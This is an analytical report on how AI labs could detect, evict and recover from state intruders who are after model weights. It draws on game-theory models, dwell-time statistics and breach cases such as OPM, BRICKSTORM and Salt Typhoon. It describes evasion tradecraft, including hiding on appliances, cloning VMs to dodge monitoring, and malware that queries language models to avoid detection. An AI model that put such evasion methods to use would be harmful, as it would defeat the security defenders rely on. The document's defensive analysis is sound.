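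*Threshold FlipThem*, by Leslie, Sherfield and Smart, studies the cases in between, where the attacker must hold t resources at once. The attacker captures them one at a time, and each reset takes all of them back. The attacker is then in control for a share of the time equal to (a/(a + r))^t. At a = 0.5 and r = 2, that share is 20% if the attacker needs one resource, 4% if it needs two, and 0.8% if it needs three. Adding a barrier inside the lab can therefore achieve far more than doubling the strength of the outer defenses or the speed of removal.

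That is a strong argument for containment, but only if each barrier takes separate work to break. If one administrator's password opens all three, the lab in effect has one barrier. Resets also have to be reasonably frequent, because an attacker who is never removed will eventually collect everything they need.

### Paying to look before resetting

A lab that resets on a schedule often disrupts its own work when no intruder is there. In *Are We Compromised?*, Pham and Cid let each player check who is in control and reset only if necessary. A check costs u, which is less than the cost d of a reset. At attack rate a, a lab on its best schedule loses √(2ad) in total from intrusions and resets if it resets without checking, or √(2au) + ad, including the cost of checks, if it checks first.

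In the first row of the FlipIt table, where d = 0.1 and there are 1.25 attacks a year, blind resets give the lab a payoff of 0.50. If a check costs 0.02, a fifth as much as a reset, the lab can raise its payoff to 0.65 by checking between five and six times a year and resetting only when a check finds an intrusion. This assumes that the attacker doesn't change its pace.

Pham and Cid prove that checking is always at least as good as resetting without checking when a check costs no more than a quarter as much as a reset, and never better when it costs as much as a reset or more. Between those limits, the better choice depends on how often attacks come. In this example, a check that costs half as much as a reset is worthwhile only if there are fewer than about 1.7 attacks a year, because a lab under constant attack may as well assume it has been compromised and reset without checking.

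Checks are worth less if they sometimes miss intruders. If a check finds an intruder with probability p, the price limit falls to p/4 of the cost of a reset, and the guarantee holds only if attacks are frequent enough. At d = 0.1, the guarantee requires only about one attack every four years if checks find nine intruders in ten. If they find half, it requires five attacks a year, and at that rate blind resets aren't worthwhile either. Missed detections matter this much because the model assumes that once a check has missed an intruder, later checks miss it too until the intruder does something new. This assumption fits patient spies quite well. A lab that doubts its own detection therefore has a better case for scheduled rebuilds than one that trusts it.

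Pham and Cid also let the defender pay to harden the system after each successful attack. If every dollar makes the next attack more expensive by the same amount, the defender should spend enough after the first success to end the contest. If each extra dollar adds less, as it might when each attack exposes only a few flaws, the defender may have to suffer several attacks before the attacker gives up. A lab that can lose its best AI model in the first attack should therefore do as much of the hardening as it can beforehand.

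### Where the games don't fit an AI lab

Van Dijk and colleagues limited the large-scale version of FlipIt to attackers who want lasting control, "as opposed to achieving a one-time mission". Stealing the weights of a trained model is a one-time mission. FlipIt therefore fits a spy who follows a lab's research for years much better than a thief who wants a single file. The payoffs in the table above would be far too optimistic for a lab worried mainly about theft of weights.

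The result that frequent resets drive attackers away also assumes that attackers quit when an attack isn't worth what they spend on it. That is reasonable for someone selling stolen passwords. But a government that considers frontier AI vital to its security may keep attacking at a loss, and it may not know what access is worth until it has some. If the attacker never quits, frequent resets only shorten intrusions, as in the two-rate calculation.

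Neither side knows the other's costs either. *When to Reset Your Keys* (Zheng, Shroff and Mohapatra, 2016) gives a method for choosing reset intervals when the defender doesn't know how quickly attacks succeed. The defender starts with long intervals, observes when compromises happen and gradually drops the intervals that perform poorly. But the method needs many observed compromises. The paper's example is Facebook, which it reports receives about 600,000 logins a day from impostors, whereas a lab may discover only a handful of state intrusions in its history. Later versions of the game add complications such as insiders (*BG-FlipIn*, 2025) and connected networks (*FlipDyn in Graphs*, 2024), so the lab has even more quantities to estimate.

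If each reset had an independent 50% chance of removing an intruder, a lab could compensate for failures by resetting twice as often. But failures probably aren't independent, because an intruder hidden in hardware that the lab never replaces will survive every reset. Suppose that break-ins occur at a rate of 0.5 a year and that one intruder in ten has a foothold that no reset can remove. The lab then has an 18% chance of acquiring a permanent intruder within four years, however often it resets. Halving the rate of break-ins lowers that chance to about 10%.

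## How long do state intruders go unnoticed, and what exposes them?

The calculations above used an invented figure of six months for an intruder's average stay. Espionage records give a similar figure, but they cover only intruders who were detected.

The best-known records come from Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates break-ins for victims. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025. It gives median dwell times, so half of the intrusions in each group went unnoticed for longer than the figure shown.

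| Intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025 | Median dwell time |
|---|---|
| All | 14 days |
| Espionage | 122 days |
| Ransomware | 9 days |
| Victim discovered the intruder | 9 days |
| Outsider warned the victim | 25 days |
| Attacker announced the break-in | 7 days |

Spies go unnoticed longer than ransomware gangs partly because a gang has to reveal itself when it locks the victim's files and demands money, while a spy service gains nothing by doing so. In 44% of ransomware cases, the victim learned of the break-in from the attacker. If an intruder's chance of discovery is the same every day, a median of 122 days before discovery means an average of about 176.

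North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs under false identities to earn money for the regime, also went unnoticed for a median of 122 days. Several kept their jobs for over a year. Their cases show how long a dishonest employee can go undetected, although they are not typical spies.

In 52% of all cases the victim found the intruder, and in 34% an outsider such as the police or a security company gave the warning. The table's nine-day figure combines spies with criminals, who are much easier to notice, so it doesn't show how quickly companies catch spies. Outsiders probably find many of the intrusions that the victim's own monitoring has missed, so the table doesn't show that they are slow either.

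### Why real stays are probably longer

These figures leave out undiscovered intrusions. Suppose that 100 spies break into companies, which find 60 of them after a median of 122 days and never find the other 40. If the 60 had the same chance of discovery every day, the median for all 100 is about 315 days. If the companies found fewer than half, the true median would have no upper limit, because most of the spies would never be caught.

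The recorded times may also be too short, because investigators can only count from the earliest trace they find. If the victim has deleted its old logs, the intruder may have arrived long before that trace.

This makes the long-term trend hard to interpret. Mandiant's overall median fell from 416 days in 2011 to 11 in 2024, then rose to 14 in 2025. Faster detection could explain the fall, but so could more ransomware, or spies who learned to avoid discovery altogether and so no longer appear in the data. Mandiant attributes the latest rise largely to espionage and North Korean workers, so it may reflect a different mix of cases more than worse defences.

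### BRICKSTORM, F5 and Volt Typhoon

*Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025), Google's account of a hacking campaign, reports that the intruders went undetected for 393 days on average. Google suspects that they were linked to China. They used a backdoor called BRICKSTORM, a hidden program that lets an attacker give commands to a machine. They mostly targeted law firms, technology companies, and suppliers of online software and outsourced business services. Some of these firms have access to their customers' systems, so one break-in can lead to many others.

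The intruders hid on network appliances and on the VMware systems that run a company's virtual machines. These devices usually can't run the monitoring software that companies put on laptops and servers, and security teams often leave them off their inventories. In at least two cases, the intruders used VMware to clone servers that held passwords or controlled logins. They could read the clones' files without switching the clones on, so the security software on them never started. The intruders typically kept two or more other appliances in reserve.

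Several victims found BRICKSTORM by scanning their backups, which in some cases still contained the malware after the intruders had deleted it from the live machines. A lab could do the same with fairly little effort, but only after somebody else has found the malware and published a description of it.

Intruders reportedly also used BRICKSTORM against F5, whose network products are common in government agencies and large firms. People briefed by F5 told Insurance Journal (2025) that the hackers entered in late 2023 through F5's own software, which staff had left exposed to the internet against the company's advice to customers. The hackers moved to F5's VMware systems and then did almost nothing for more than a year, a common way to wait until the victim's logs expire. F5 discovered them on 9 August 2025, after roughly 20 months. CyberScoop reported that the US Justice Department had allowed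 F5 to delay announcing the breach, which it did on 15 October.

The F5 breach is a useful comparison for AI labs because the intruders reached the company's research and development. According to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, they had long-term access to F5's product development systems and its engineers' knowledge platform. They took source code and details of flaws that F5 had not yet fixed. The equivalent at a lab would be training code and research notes. In *Lessons we are learning from our security incident* (2025), F5's security chief admitted that the company's controls had been "uneven" but didn't explain how F5 noticed the intruders, so the case offers little evidence about how to detect them.

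Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group that targets critical infrastructure, has stayed even longer. In an early 2024 advisory, *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*, American agencies reported signs that the group had kept access to some victims' systems for at least five years. It uses valid accounts and the administrative tools already on its victims' machines, a technique called living off the land, so there is little malware to find. If the agencies are right, those victims' own monitoring missed the group for all that time. Mandiant also reports multi-year intrusions in three campaigns besides BRICKSTORM, one of them by a group that overlaps with Salt Typhoon, which is known for breaking into phone companies.

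### How continuous detection works

Detection starts with logs, the records that computers keep of logins, running programs, opened files and network connections. A lab can copy them to a central store and set an alarm to go off if any machine stops sending them. This makes it harder for intruders to hide by wiping login records or changing the dates on files, as some have done.

Storage is expensive, so companies delete logs early. Mandiant found that many keep them for only 90 days, and even 360 days of logs wouldn't go back to the start of an average BRICKSTORM intrusion. Detailed records from monitoring software on laptops and servers typically last seven to 30 days. A lab without old logs may still detect an intruder's current activity, but it probably won't learn how the intruder got in or what they took.

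Older detection tools search logs for known malware or for internet addresses that attackers have used before, but the BRICKSTORM group reused neither from one victim to the next. Behavioural baselines are better suited to catching such intruders, and Kutscher (2026) recommends them in *M-Trends 2026*, a summary of Mandiant's findings. The defender works out what is normal for each account or machine and investigates any departure from it. For example, a firewall should contact the internet only to fetch updates or send crash reports, and should rarely log in to a user's desktop.

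Looking for unusual activity works best on machines that do the same thing every day. AI researchers routinely start huge jobs at odd hours and move terabytes of data, so an intruder with a researcher's password may not look unusual. Normal behaviour is much easier to describe for a server that only stores weights.

Decoys, such as fake passwords, files or servers, cause few false alarms and can catch an intruder who uses valid accounts and no malware. If one in ten stored passwords on a network is a decoy, an intruder who tries ten at random has a 65% chance of setting off an alarm. But an employee the intruder has recruited may be able to identify the decoys.

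In threat hunting, analysts assume an intruder is already inside and search without waiting for an alarm. Yoder and colleagues advise starting a hunt for BRICKSTORM with a list of every appliance the company owns, including those it meant to retire. The hunters then scan appliances and backups for the malware, check which devices have contacted the internet, and look for cloned servers and administrator accounts that existed only briefly. They can also sort events by how often they occur and examine the rarest. Mandiant thinks regular hunting can shorten dwell times significantly, but it doesn't say by how much, and it sells this kind of work.

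Governments can sometimes spot intruders that a lab can't, for instance by spying on the attackers or by noticing the same technique at several victims. They may also hold information back. On 15 October 2025 the American and British governments issued warnings about the F5 breach, as did the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security in its *Alert* (2025). By then F5 had known about the intruders for over two months. Delaying a warning can help investigators, but in the meantime other possible victims don't know they should be searching.

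### A hundred false alarms a day

Suppose a lab's systems record 100 million events a day and its detector wrongly flags one harmless event in a million. Even this low error rate produces 100 false alarms a day, or 36,500 a year. If the lab suffers one real intrusion a year and the detector flags it once, the chance that any given alarm is real is about one in 36,500. For an alarm to be as likely real as false, the detector would have to wrongly flag only one harmless event in 36.5 billion.

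At half an hour per alarm, the lab would need about nine full-time analysts, which is manageable for a large company. The bigger problem is that analysts who have dismissed thousands of harmless alarms will probably dismiss the real one too. The lab also can't rebuild its systems or interrogate its staff every time an alarm goes off.

An intruder usually does more than one suspicious thing, so a lab can look for alarms that occur together. If the 100 daily false alarms fell at random across 10,000 machines, there would be only about 28 cases a year, across the whole network, of a machine raising three or more in a week. An intruder who set off three alarms on one machine in a week would then be fairly easy to pick out. In practice the gain would be smaller, because one badly configured server can raise dozens of false alarms. A patient intruder can also defeat the method, as the F5 hackers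 would probably have done by setting off very few alarms during their quiet year.

Watching fewer events helps even more. If the servers that hold the weights make only 1,000 outgoing transfers a day, the same detector raises one false alarm about every three years. The lab could make it a thousand times more sensitive and still check only one false alarm a day. This only works if containment measures already restrict the weights to a few servers with few ways out. It does much less to protect algorithmic insights, which staff share in chats, documents and meetings all day.

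### What AI has changed

The newest broad statistics on break-ins cover 2025, when AI had not yet changed break-ins much. Kutscher wrote in March 2026 that Mandiant did not consider 2025 the year when breaches were "the direct result of AI". Most breaches still came from human mistakes and badly run systems.

Attackers have used AI inside networks they broke into. Two malicious programs, PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL, query a language model while they run to help avoid detection. Another, QUIETVAULT, uses AI tools already on the victim's machine to search for configuration files that help it steal login tokens. This could work well in an AI lab, where such tools are common and their searches look like ordinary work.

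Some criminals break into networks and pass the access to another group. The median time before this hand-off fell from over eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Mandiant's explanation is that the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in, so reading the drop as an effect of AI would be a mistake.

Sperisen and colleagues found that AI has become much better at hacking since 2025, even when novices use it. It also helps people find software flaws faster. AI may help a state service that already has skilled hackers mainly by speeding up the search through the victim's network, since an agent can read files and try passwords around the clock. It does little to speed up the copying of weights, which depends on how much data can leave the building. But if the search takes a day instead of a month, the lab has almost a month less to notice the intruders.

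Defenders' most obvious use for AI is investigating alarms. An agent can look into all 100 of the day's false alarms quickly and cheaply, leaving human analysts with a short list. It helps less against an intruder who behaves normally enough to set off no alarms. AI can also search old logs if the lab has kept them. Nobody seems to have published figures on how much any of this had shortened espionage dwell times by late 2026.

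### How fast would a lab have to be?

To prevent a theft of weights, the lab has to find and remove the intruder before the copying is finished. Copying takes about 23 days at one megabyte per second. The table assumes that the intruder starts copying on arrival, that the chance of discovery is the same every day, and that the lab removes the intruder immediately after discovery.

| Median time to discovery | Share of thefts the lab prevents |
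|---|---|
| 272 days (the median that BRICKSTORM's average of 393 days would imply) | 6% |
| 122 days (espionage in 2025) | 12% |
| 23 days | 50% |
| 9 days (ransomware in 2025) | 83% |
| 7 days | 90% |

To prevent nine thefts in ten, a lab would need to find spies slightly faster than companies find ransomware gangs, many of which announce themselves. If the intruder could copy at 100 megabytes per second, the lab's median detection time would need to be about an hour and 40 minutes. These figures are somewhat too pessimistic, because a large transfer is easier to notice than an intruder who is quietly maintaining access. A lab that closely monitors outgoing data might catch a thief during the copying even if it had missed the intrusion for months.

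The argument for eviction looks stronger when the aim is to protect later models. Suppose a lab finishes a new model every four months. With a median discovery time of 122 days, an intruder has an even chance of still being there when the next model is finished and a one-in-eight chance of lasting a year. Cutting the median to one month would reduce the chance of lasting until the next model to about 6%, and a month is a much more realistic target than a week or an hour.

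No organisation seems to have shown that it can find a top state service's intruders even that fast. Anthropic has described the most capable state attackers as out of scope for its current safeguards. Such a record would also be hard to prove, because a company that has caught some spies can't tell how many it missed. The nearest substitute is a test by a red team, a group of friendly hackers who imitate a real attacker. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), the shorter edition for executives, advises companies to time how long their defenders take to notice such a team using legitimate tools already on the system or breaking in through network appliances. A lab could publish its times, although a red team hired for a few weeks can't imitate an intruder who is willing to stay inactive for a year.

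## Can a state intruder be removed for good?

A lab that detects a spy in its systems still has to get the spy out. Defenders have a detailed procedure for this, but few victims have been able to show that it worked. At least one victim removed an intruder while a second intruder kept stealing.

### The steps of an eviction

In 2020 Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, got into several American government agencies through malicious code it had hidden in Orion, a network management program made by SolarWinds. CISA's *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise*, dated May 2021, sets out three phases for getting the spies out, and the order of the steps matters.

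The first phase is a search. The agency works out which of its systems trust one another, because a login stolen on one may open the rest. It lists every credential the intruder could have taken, traces where each was used, and investigates those systems too. If it can't confirm that every use was harmless, it should assume the intruder has the highest level of access. It also increases monitoring and lets fewer machines reach the internet. Some of these changes could alert the intruder, so a defender who wants to search quietly would probably make the most visible ones last.

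In the second phase, the agency disconnects the whole network from the internet, which stops the intruder from reacting. It then resets the password of the account that Windows networks use to sign login tickets, because an intruder who has stolen that password can forge a login for anyone. The agency has to reset it twice, because Windows also keeps the previous password. Staff delete the malware they have found, check the software on network devices against the maker's original, cancel login tokens they can't account for, and reinstall every machine the intruder altered. They change the passwords of administrators, ordinary users, automated services and network devices, clean up the cloud accounts separately, and restart everything. Any machine they haven't finished with stays off the network.

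Doing all this during one disconnection prevents the intruder from using one foothold to restore another. If the agency changed its passwords while hidden software was still running and connected, the intruder could collect the new ones. The FlipThem model led to the same advice, that when an intruder has several entrances, the defender should close them all together.

The last phase starts with a report to the agency's leaders on the remaining risk, so they can decide when to reconnect. Over the next 60 days, staff tighten control of administrator accounts. They also watch for the intruder's return, since the SVR had shown "extreme patience" in earlier operations.

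CISA expected the disconnection to last three to five days. A lab that did this every quarter would be offline for about 4% of the year, though a training run that didn't need the internet could continue. That 4% is well below the 10% slowdown that Aschenbrenner thought might hurt a lab acting alone. But the search and the later tightening of security take much longer, and agencies had up to 90 days to complete the work. The guidance also covers office networks and Microsoft cloud accounts, which are only part of what a lab would have to clean.

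Even for those, CISA (2021) said only that the guidance would reduce the likelihood of an intruder keeping a foothold. Four years later the agency released free software to help defenders plan (CISA, *Eviction Strategies Tool Released*, 2025). Investigators enter what they have found, and the tool matches it with countermeasures from a database and produces a plan. According to MeriTalk, Jermaine Roebuck, who leads threat hunting at the agency, said that organisations had struggled to choose the right steps and put them in the right order. The tool should help with that, but it can't suggest a countermeasure for a foothold that nobody has found.

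### When to act

A lab that acts as soon as it sees an intruder will probably miss some footholds, and the intruder will learn that the lab is looking. If the lab waits until it has found every foothold, the intruder has more time to steal.

Suppose an intruder has five footholds, and each hidden one has a 50% chance of being found each month. The table shows the chance that the lab has found all of them, first if the intruder adds no more and then if it adds an average of one a month. The numbers are invented for illustration.

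| Months of searching | No new footholds | One new foothold a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 2% |
| 3 | 51% | 15% |
| 6 | 92% | 22% |
| 12 | Over 99% | 24% |

A lab that waits can find all the footholds of an intruder who adds no new ones. If the intruder keeps adding them, the chance of finding them all never rises above 24%, and most of the benefit of waiting comes in the first few months. A lab usually can't tell which kind of intruder it has, because any new footholds would be among those it hasn't found.

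Waiting is also riskier in an AI lab than in most offices. A thief copying weights at one megabyte per second would finish in about 23 days, and by then the lab in this example would have about a 1% chance of having found all five footholds. If an intruder is close to the weights, the lab should probably evict them at once, even though it may have to do so again.

Containment makes the choice easier. A lab could disconnect the weights from everything else on the first day, then search the rest of its network for months. Similarly, CISA allows an agency that can identify every compromised machine to disconnect only those. The intruder may well notice the disconnection and go quiet or add footholds elsewhere, but it can't take the weights during the search. Isolating the weights does little to protect algorithmic insights.

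### How one eviction missed the intruder who mattered

The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) keeps the government's staff records, including background-check files for security clearances, which contain details of people's debts, drug use and mental health. OPM's failed attempt to remove intruders is unusually well documented because Republican staff on the House Oversight Committee spent a year investigating it for the committee's report, *The OPM Data Breach* (2016).

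On 20 March 2014 the government's computer emergency team told OPM that data was leaving its network. OPM decided to watch the hacker, whom the House Oversight Committee calls Hacker X1, and learn more before acting. While it watched, X1 took manuals and other documents about the systems that held the background checks. A witness told the committee that the documents would help an attacker understand how the systems fitted together, and that some might contain account names, according to the committee's *Timeline of Key Events* (2016).

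On 7 May a second intruder, Hacker X2, logged in with a password belonging to KeyPoint, a contractor that carried out background checks. X2 installed malware and created a hidden entrance. OPM didn't notice, although it had increased its monitoring in March and was looking for intruders at the time.

OPM then saw X1 install software that records keystrokes on several database administrators' computers, and decided that the hacker was getting too close. "The risk of kicking them out too early had come and gone," OPM's head of security operations, Jeff Wagner, told the committee, as quoted in CBS News' *Report slams government agency for missed opportunities before hack*. The agency called its plan to evict X1 the "Big Bang" and scheduled it for a three-day weekend in late May. The committee dates the eviction to 27 May, the Tuesday after that weekend. Staff removed X1 by resetting administrator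 accounts, making new accounts for users whose old ones X1 had taken over, and taking compromised machines offline.

X2 was still in the network, and in June it connected to servers that supported the background checks and probably reached OPM's mainframe. In July and August it copied the background-check files, which covered 21.5 million people. In December it took 4.2 million personnel records from a data centre at the Interior Department, and on or around 26 March 2015 it took the fingerprints of 5.6 million people. Krebs on Security (2016) noted that the CIA later withdrew a number of officers from Beijing because China could have identified them by checking which embassy staff were missing from the stolen files.

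OPM learned about X2 on 15 April 2015, 323 days after the Big Bang. A contractor had noticed traffic to opmsecurity.org, a website registered to Steve Rogers, the real name of Captain America. The attackers had set up the site in April 2014, before the Big Bang. An engineer said that the new malware scanner OPM deployed raised many alerts.

Requiring a second proof of identity for remote logins, an ordinary preventive measure, would have done more to keep X2 out than an earlier eviction. X2 arrived on the 48th day of the watch, and the eviction came on the 68th. An eviction on 6 May, the day before X2 arrived, might not have helped, because X2 could still have logged in unless OPM had also changed the contractor's password. About 99% of users needed only a password to get into the network, according to Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016). The committee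 thought that requiring the second proof, which OPM did only in early 2015, would have shut the intruder out.

OPM mistakenly treated the hacker it could see as the whole intrusion. The committee concluded that the two hackers were probably connected and possibly coordinated, based on their shared target and similar methods. If so, X1's departure may have helped X2, because OPM thought it had dealt with the problem.

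According to the House Oversight Committee, OPM spent about $2 million a year on preventing attacks and $5 million a year on detecting, analysing and mitigating them in fiscal years 2013 to 2015. The federal government as a whole spent more on prevention than on detection in all three years. OPM is only one small agency, and $7 million a year was very little to protect such valuable records, so the total may have mattered more than how it was divided. Still, its case is some evidence that moving money from prevention to detection isn't enough.

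OPM also couldn't reconstruct what it had lost. Malware found in 2015 showed that attackers had been in the network since July 2012, but the agency had kept so few logs that about 17 months of their activity will probably remain unknown. Stored records of network traffic did let investigators find the December theft, according to FCW's *The OPM breach details you haven't seen* (2015).

OPM disagreed with much of the committee's account, and the senior Democrat on the committee, Elijah Cummings, refused to support it, partly because he thought it underplayed the role of contractors. X2 got in with a contractor's password, which supports his objection. AI labs also rely on cloud providers and outside staff, so an eviction would have to cover their accounts too.

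### Three later attempts

The victims in three later cases were larger and better equipped than OPM, but none has published evidence that would let an outsider confirm that the intruder is gone.

| Intruder and victim | Time spent on removal | Basis for judging success |
|---|---|---|
| Salt Typhoon, US telephone companies | Over six months at some companies, with no confirmed end | Statements by the companies and the FBI |
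| UNC3886, four telecom companies in Singapore | Over 11 months | Government statement that it contained the attack |
| Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft | About a day for email accounts, then at least two months of further attacks | Microsoft's own investigation |

Salt Typhoon is a Chinese state group that broke into telephone companies to collect call records and intelligence on senior American officials. The government began investigating in late spring 2024. On 3 December, officials confirmed that the hackers still had access and said the full extent of the intrusions was not yet known, according to Axios' *Telcos struggle to boot Chinese hackers from networks* (2024). That day, officials also advised the companies to take steps such as keeping logs, listing every device and changing default passwords. It is very hard for a company that hasn't taken these steps to find all the places where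 an intruder has access.

T-Mobile did better because it caught the hackers before they spread. They had reached only a few devices at the edge of its network, including a router, and the company was "highly confident" that it had closed the way in, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Insurance Journal's *T-Mobile Caught Hackers Early, Averting Data Leak* (2024). The search still took months. SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026) recounts that it ended when the security chief, Jeff Simon, and three colleagues cut a compromised machine's cable at a data centre in Bellevue, Washington. PhoneArena reported that T-Mobile later switched the router back on in isolation to study it, but too late to learn anything about the attackers.

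The situation at other companies is much less clear. In 2025 the FBI's cyber chief, Brett Leatherman, called the hackers "largely contained" and "dormant", according to *Salt typhoon telecom hackers are not actively infiltrating information*. But a dormant intruder still has a foothold. By December 2025 the companies had given no evidence of removing the hackers, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Experts Agree U.S. Communications Networks Remain Vulnerable Following Salt Typhoon Hack*. Senator Mark Warner warned that month that the hackers were probably still inside.

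The best evidence may be in security assessments Mandiant did for AT&T and Verizon. Senator Maria Cantwell asked for them, but she says both companies stopped Mandiant from handing them over (Nextgov/FCW, *Senator says AT&T and Verizon blocked release of Salt Typhoon security reports*, 2026). Cantwell is a critic of the companies, and they could have good reasons to keep a list of their weaknesses private. Nobody seems to have settled the matter publicly since.

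Singapore's government has been more open. In March 2025 it began an operation against UNC3886, a group that Mandiant has linked to China, after Singapore's four main telecom companies found the hackers in their networks. More than 100 defenders from six agencies took part, according to CSA's *Largest Multi-Agency Cyber Operation Mounted to Counter Threat* (2026), a statement from the national cybersecurity agency. That would be about 90 years of skilled labour if they all worked on it full time for 11 months, though many probably didn't. The hackers had got past one firewall through a flaw that had no known fix, and they hid with rootkits, programs that conceal other malware, so the defenders had to check whole networks instead of following a few alarms.

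The agency reported that it had closed the group's access points, that the hackers had stolen a small amount of technical data, and that it had found no sign that they took customer records. It didn't claim to have removed the hackers for good. Josephine Teo, the minister in charge, said in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo* (2026) that the operation had limited the attackers' activities "for now" and that they would not easily give up trying to regain "a firmer foothold". Later in 2026 CSA said that the operation had successfully contained the incident. Containing an intruder is easier to demonstrate than removing one, and it may be enough for a phone network that has to keep running. It might not be enough for an AI lab that had lost even a small amount of technical data, since the lab's most valuable insights would fit in a few pages.

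Midnight Blizzard is Microsoft's name for the SVR hackers behind the SolarWinds operation. In late November 2023 they guessed the password of an old Microsoft test account that required no second proof of identity, and used it to reach the email of senior leaders and of security and legal staff. Microsoft discovered them on 12 January 2024 and reported that it had cut off their access to the email accounts within about a day.

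But the hackers kept the emails, and some contained passwords and other secrets. In March 2024 Microsoft announced that the group had used what it stole to get into some of the company's source code and internal systems. The group had also increased its attempts to guess passwords by as much as tenfold between January and February. Microsoft couldn't shut the hackers out alone, because some of the secrets belonged to customers who had emailed them to Microsoft, and these could give access to the customers' own systems. In April the American government ordered federal agencies to find and change any of their secrets that the hackers might have read.

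A lab would have the same problem. Engineers paste access keys into chats, notebooks and code, and an intruder who has read these for six months may have thousands of keys. After evicting the intruder, the lab has to cancel every key the intruder could have seen, including those that partners and suppliers issued. Both intruders and defenders can use AI to help find the keys.

### Why removed intruders come back

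An intruder who has lost access still knows which staff have useful permissions, how the network is laid out and where the valuable files are. X1's stolen manuals and Microsoft's emails gave the attackers this kind of advantage. FlipLeakage is more realistic than FlipIt on this point because its resets are partial.

In the first example of the two-rate model, an intruder was inside the lab 20% of the time. If what the intruder has learned lets it return after six months instead of two years, that share rises to 50%, even though the lab still removes it after six months. To get back to 20%, the lab would have to remove intruders after an average of six weeks, or make the old route as hard to use as it was before. Changing passwords and closing the original entrance is probably cheaper than quadrupling the speed of detection and removal.

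State intruders do return. Volt Typhoon built another hacking network after an American crackdown, according to *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The article describes new research that traces a three-year operation against government, defence and infrastructure networks. The crackdown may have delayed the group and cost it money, but the group didn't stop, whereas FlipIt's attackers stop when attacks become unprofitable.

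Legal removal can be incomplete too. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds*, reports that a congressional investigation found three state-owned Chinese carriers had kept equipment, data centre space and network connections in the United States despite federal action against them. One of their networks appeared on routes to Salt Typhoon's servers, although this doesn't show that the carrier helped the hackers.

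Intruders can return most easily where the original weakness remains, so evicting them from such a network may gain very little time. In November 2025 the Federal Communications Commission withdrew rules it had introduced after the Salt Typhoon intrusions, while conceding that attackers were still exploiting flaws in the phone networks. An American cyber agency had warned about telecom security years before those intrusions, according to iTnews' *US was warned of telecom security risks years before Salt Typhoon*.

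### How would a lab know that the intruder had gone?

After the Big Bang, OPM saw no sign of an intruder for almost 11 months, and in that time it lost nearly all the data that mattered. Seeing no sign of an intruder is good evidence that the intruder is gone only if the lab would have noticed one who was still there.

Suppose that after evicting an intruder, a lab thinks there is a 50% chance that a foothold remains, and that each month's search would find a remaining foothold 30% of the time. If six months of searching find nothing, the chance that one remains falls to about 11%, and after a year it is 1%. But if the lab's searches can never find one in five surviving footholds, the chance is still 17% after a year, and more of the same searching will hardly lower it. The lab would have to search differently, for example by examining network appliances that can't run its monitoring software.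 It could also rebuild machines that appear clean, in case some malware has survived an ordinary reinstallation.

Attempts to get back in are a more encouraging sign. A group that can read a company's email has little reason to guess passwords, so the surge in password guessing against Microsoft in February 2024 suggests that Midnight Blizzard had lost at least some of its access. This evidence is weak because a spy service could keep one foothold in reserve while another team guesses passwords. A government spying on the attackers may be able to find out whether they still receive data from the lab, which the lab can't learn from its own logs.

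A lab can also bring in investigators who had no part in the eviction and so have no reason to defend it. They should look for other intruders as well as the one the lab removed, since OPM's plan worked against X1 but missed another intruder. They could plant decoys that the removed intruder would recognise as valuable, such as a fake copy of a key it had stolen, and see whether anyone uses them. Singapore's telecom companies are using joint threat hunts and penetration tests, in which friendly hackers try to break in. The lab's leaders can judge the results, but governments and customers can do so only if they see the findings, which have stayed private at AT&T and Verizon. A lab that wants others to trust its eviction would therefore have to agree beforehand to share the findings with them.

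## What does rebuilding a lab's systems from scratch remove, and at what cost?

An eviction removes only the footholds that defenders find or happen to wipe. A clean-room rebuild, which reinstalls everything from trusted sources on a schedule, can also remove footholds nobody has found. If a lab did this every three months and it always worked, an intruder who arrived on a random day would last about six weeks on average and at most 13 weeks, even if the lab never detected them. In the espionage cases that Mandiant investigated in 2025, the median time before discovery was 122 days, or about 17 weeks.

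Scheduled rebuilds would help protect later models but would do much less to prevent a quick theft. An intruder, especially one who knew the dates, would often have time to copy a model's weights before the next rebuild.

### Cleaning machines without looking for intruders

The idea comes from research on services that keep working when some of their computers fail or give false answers. *Proactive Recovery in a Byzantine-Fault-Tolerant System* (Castro and Liskov, 2000) described a file service that ran on four computers, each with a full copy of the files. Users' software accepted an answer only if two computers gave it, so an attacker who controlled one could not corrupt the result. Earlier systems of this kind failed once the attacker controlled a second computer, even if that took years. Castro and Liskov restarted each computer every few minutes, whether or not anything seemed wrong,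 so the attacker had to control two of them within the same few minutes.

Each recovery starts on a timer that an attacker can't change without physical access. The computer saves its data, restarts with software from a write-protected disk, and replaces the keys it uses to communicate with the other computers, since an attacker may have copied the old ones. It then compares its data with theirs and replaces anything out of date or corrupt with their copies. The computers take turns, so the service keeps running.

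Castro and Liskov timed recoveries in which they simulated the restarts and some of the protective hardware. With about 200 megabytes of files, a recovery took 43 seconds, including nine for checking and fetching data. With a gigabyte, it took 144 seconds, including 107 for the data. An AI lab stores millions of times as much, so checking data could easily become the slowest part of its rebuild.

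The method keeps the service's answers correct but doesn't keep the data secret, which is a serious limit for a lab that fears theft, because a thief needs only one of the four copies. It also fails if one flaw lets an attacker into all the computers at about the same time, so Castro and Liskov suggested using different operating systems and different administrators.

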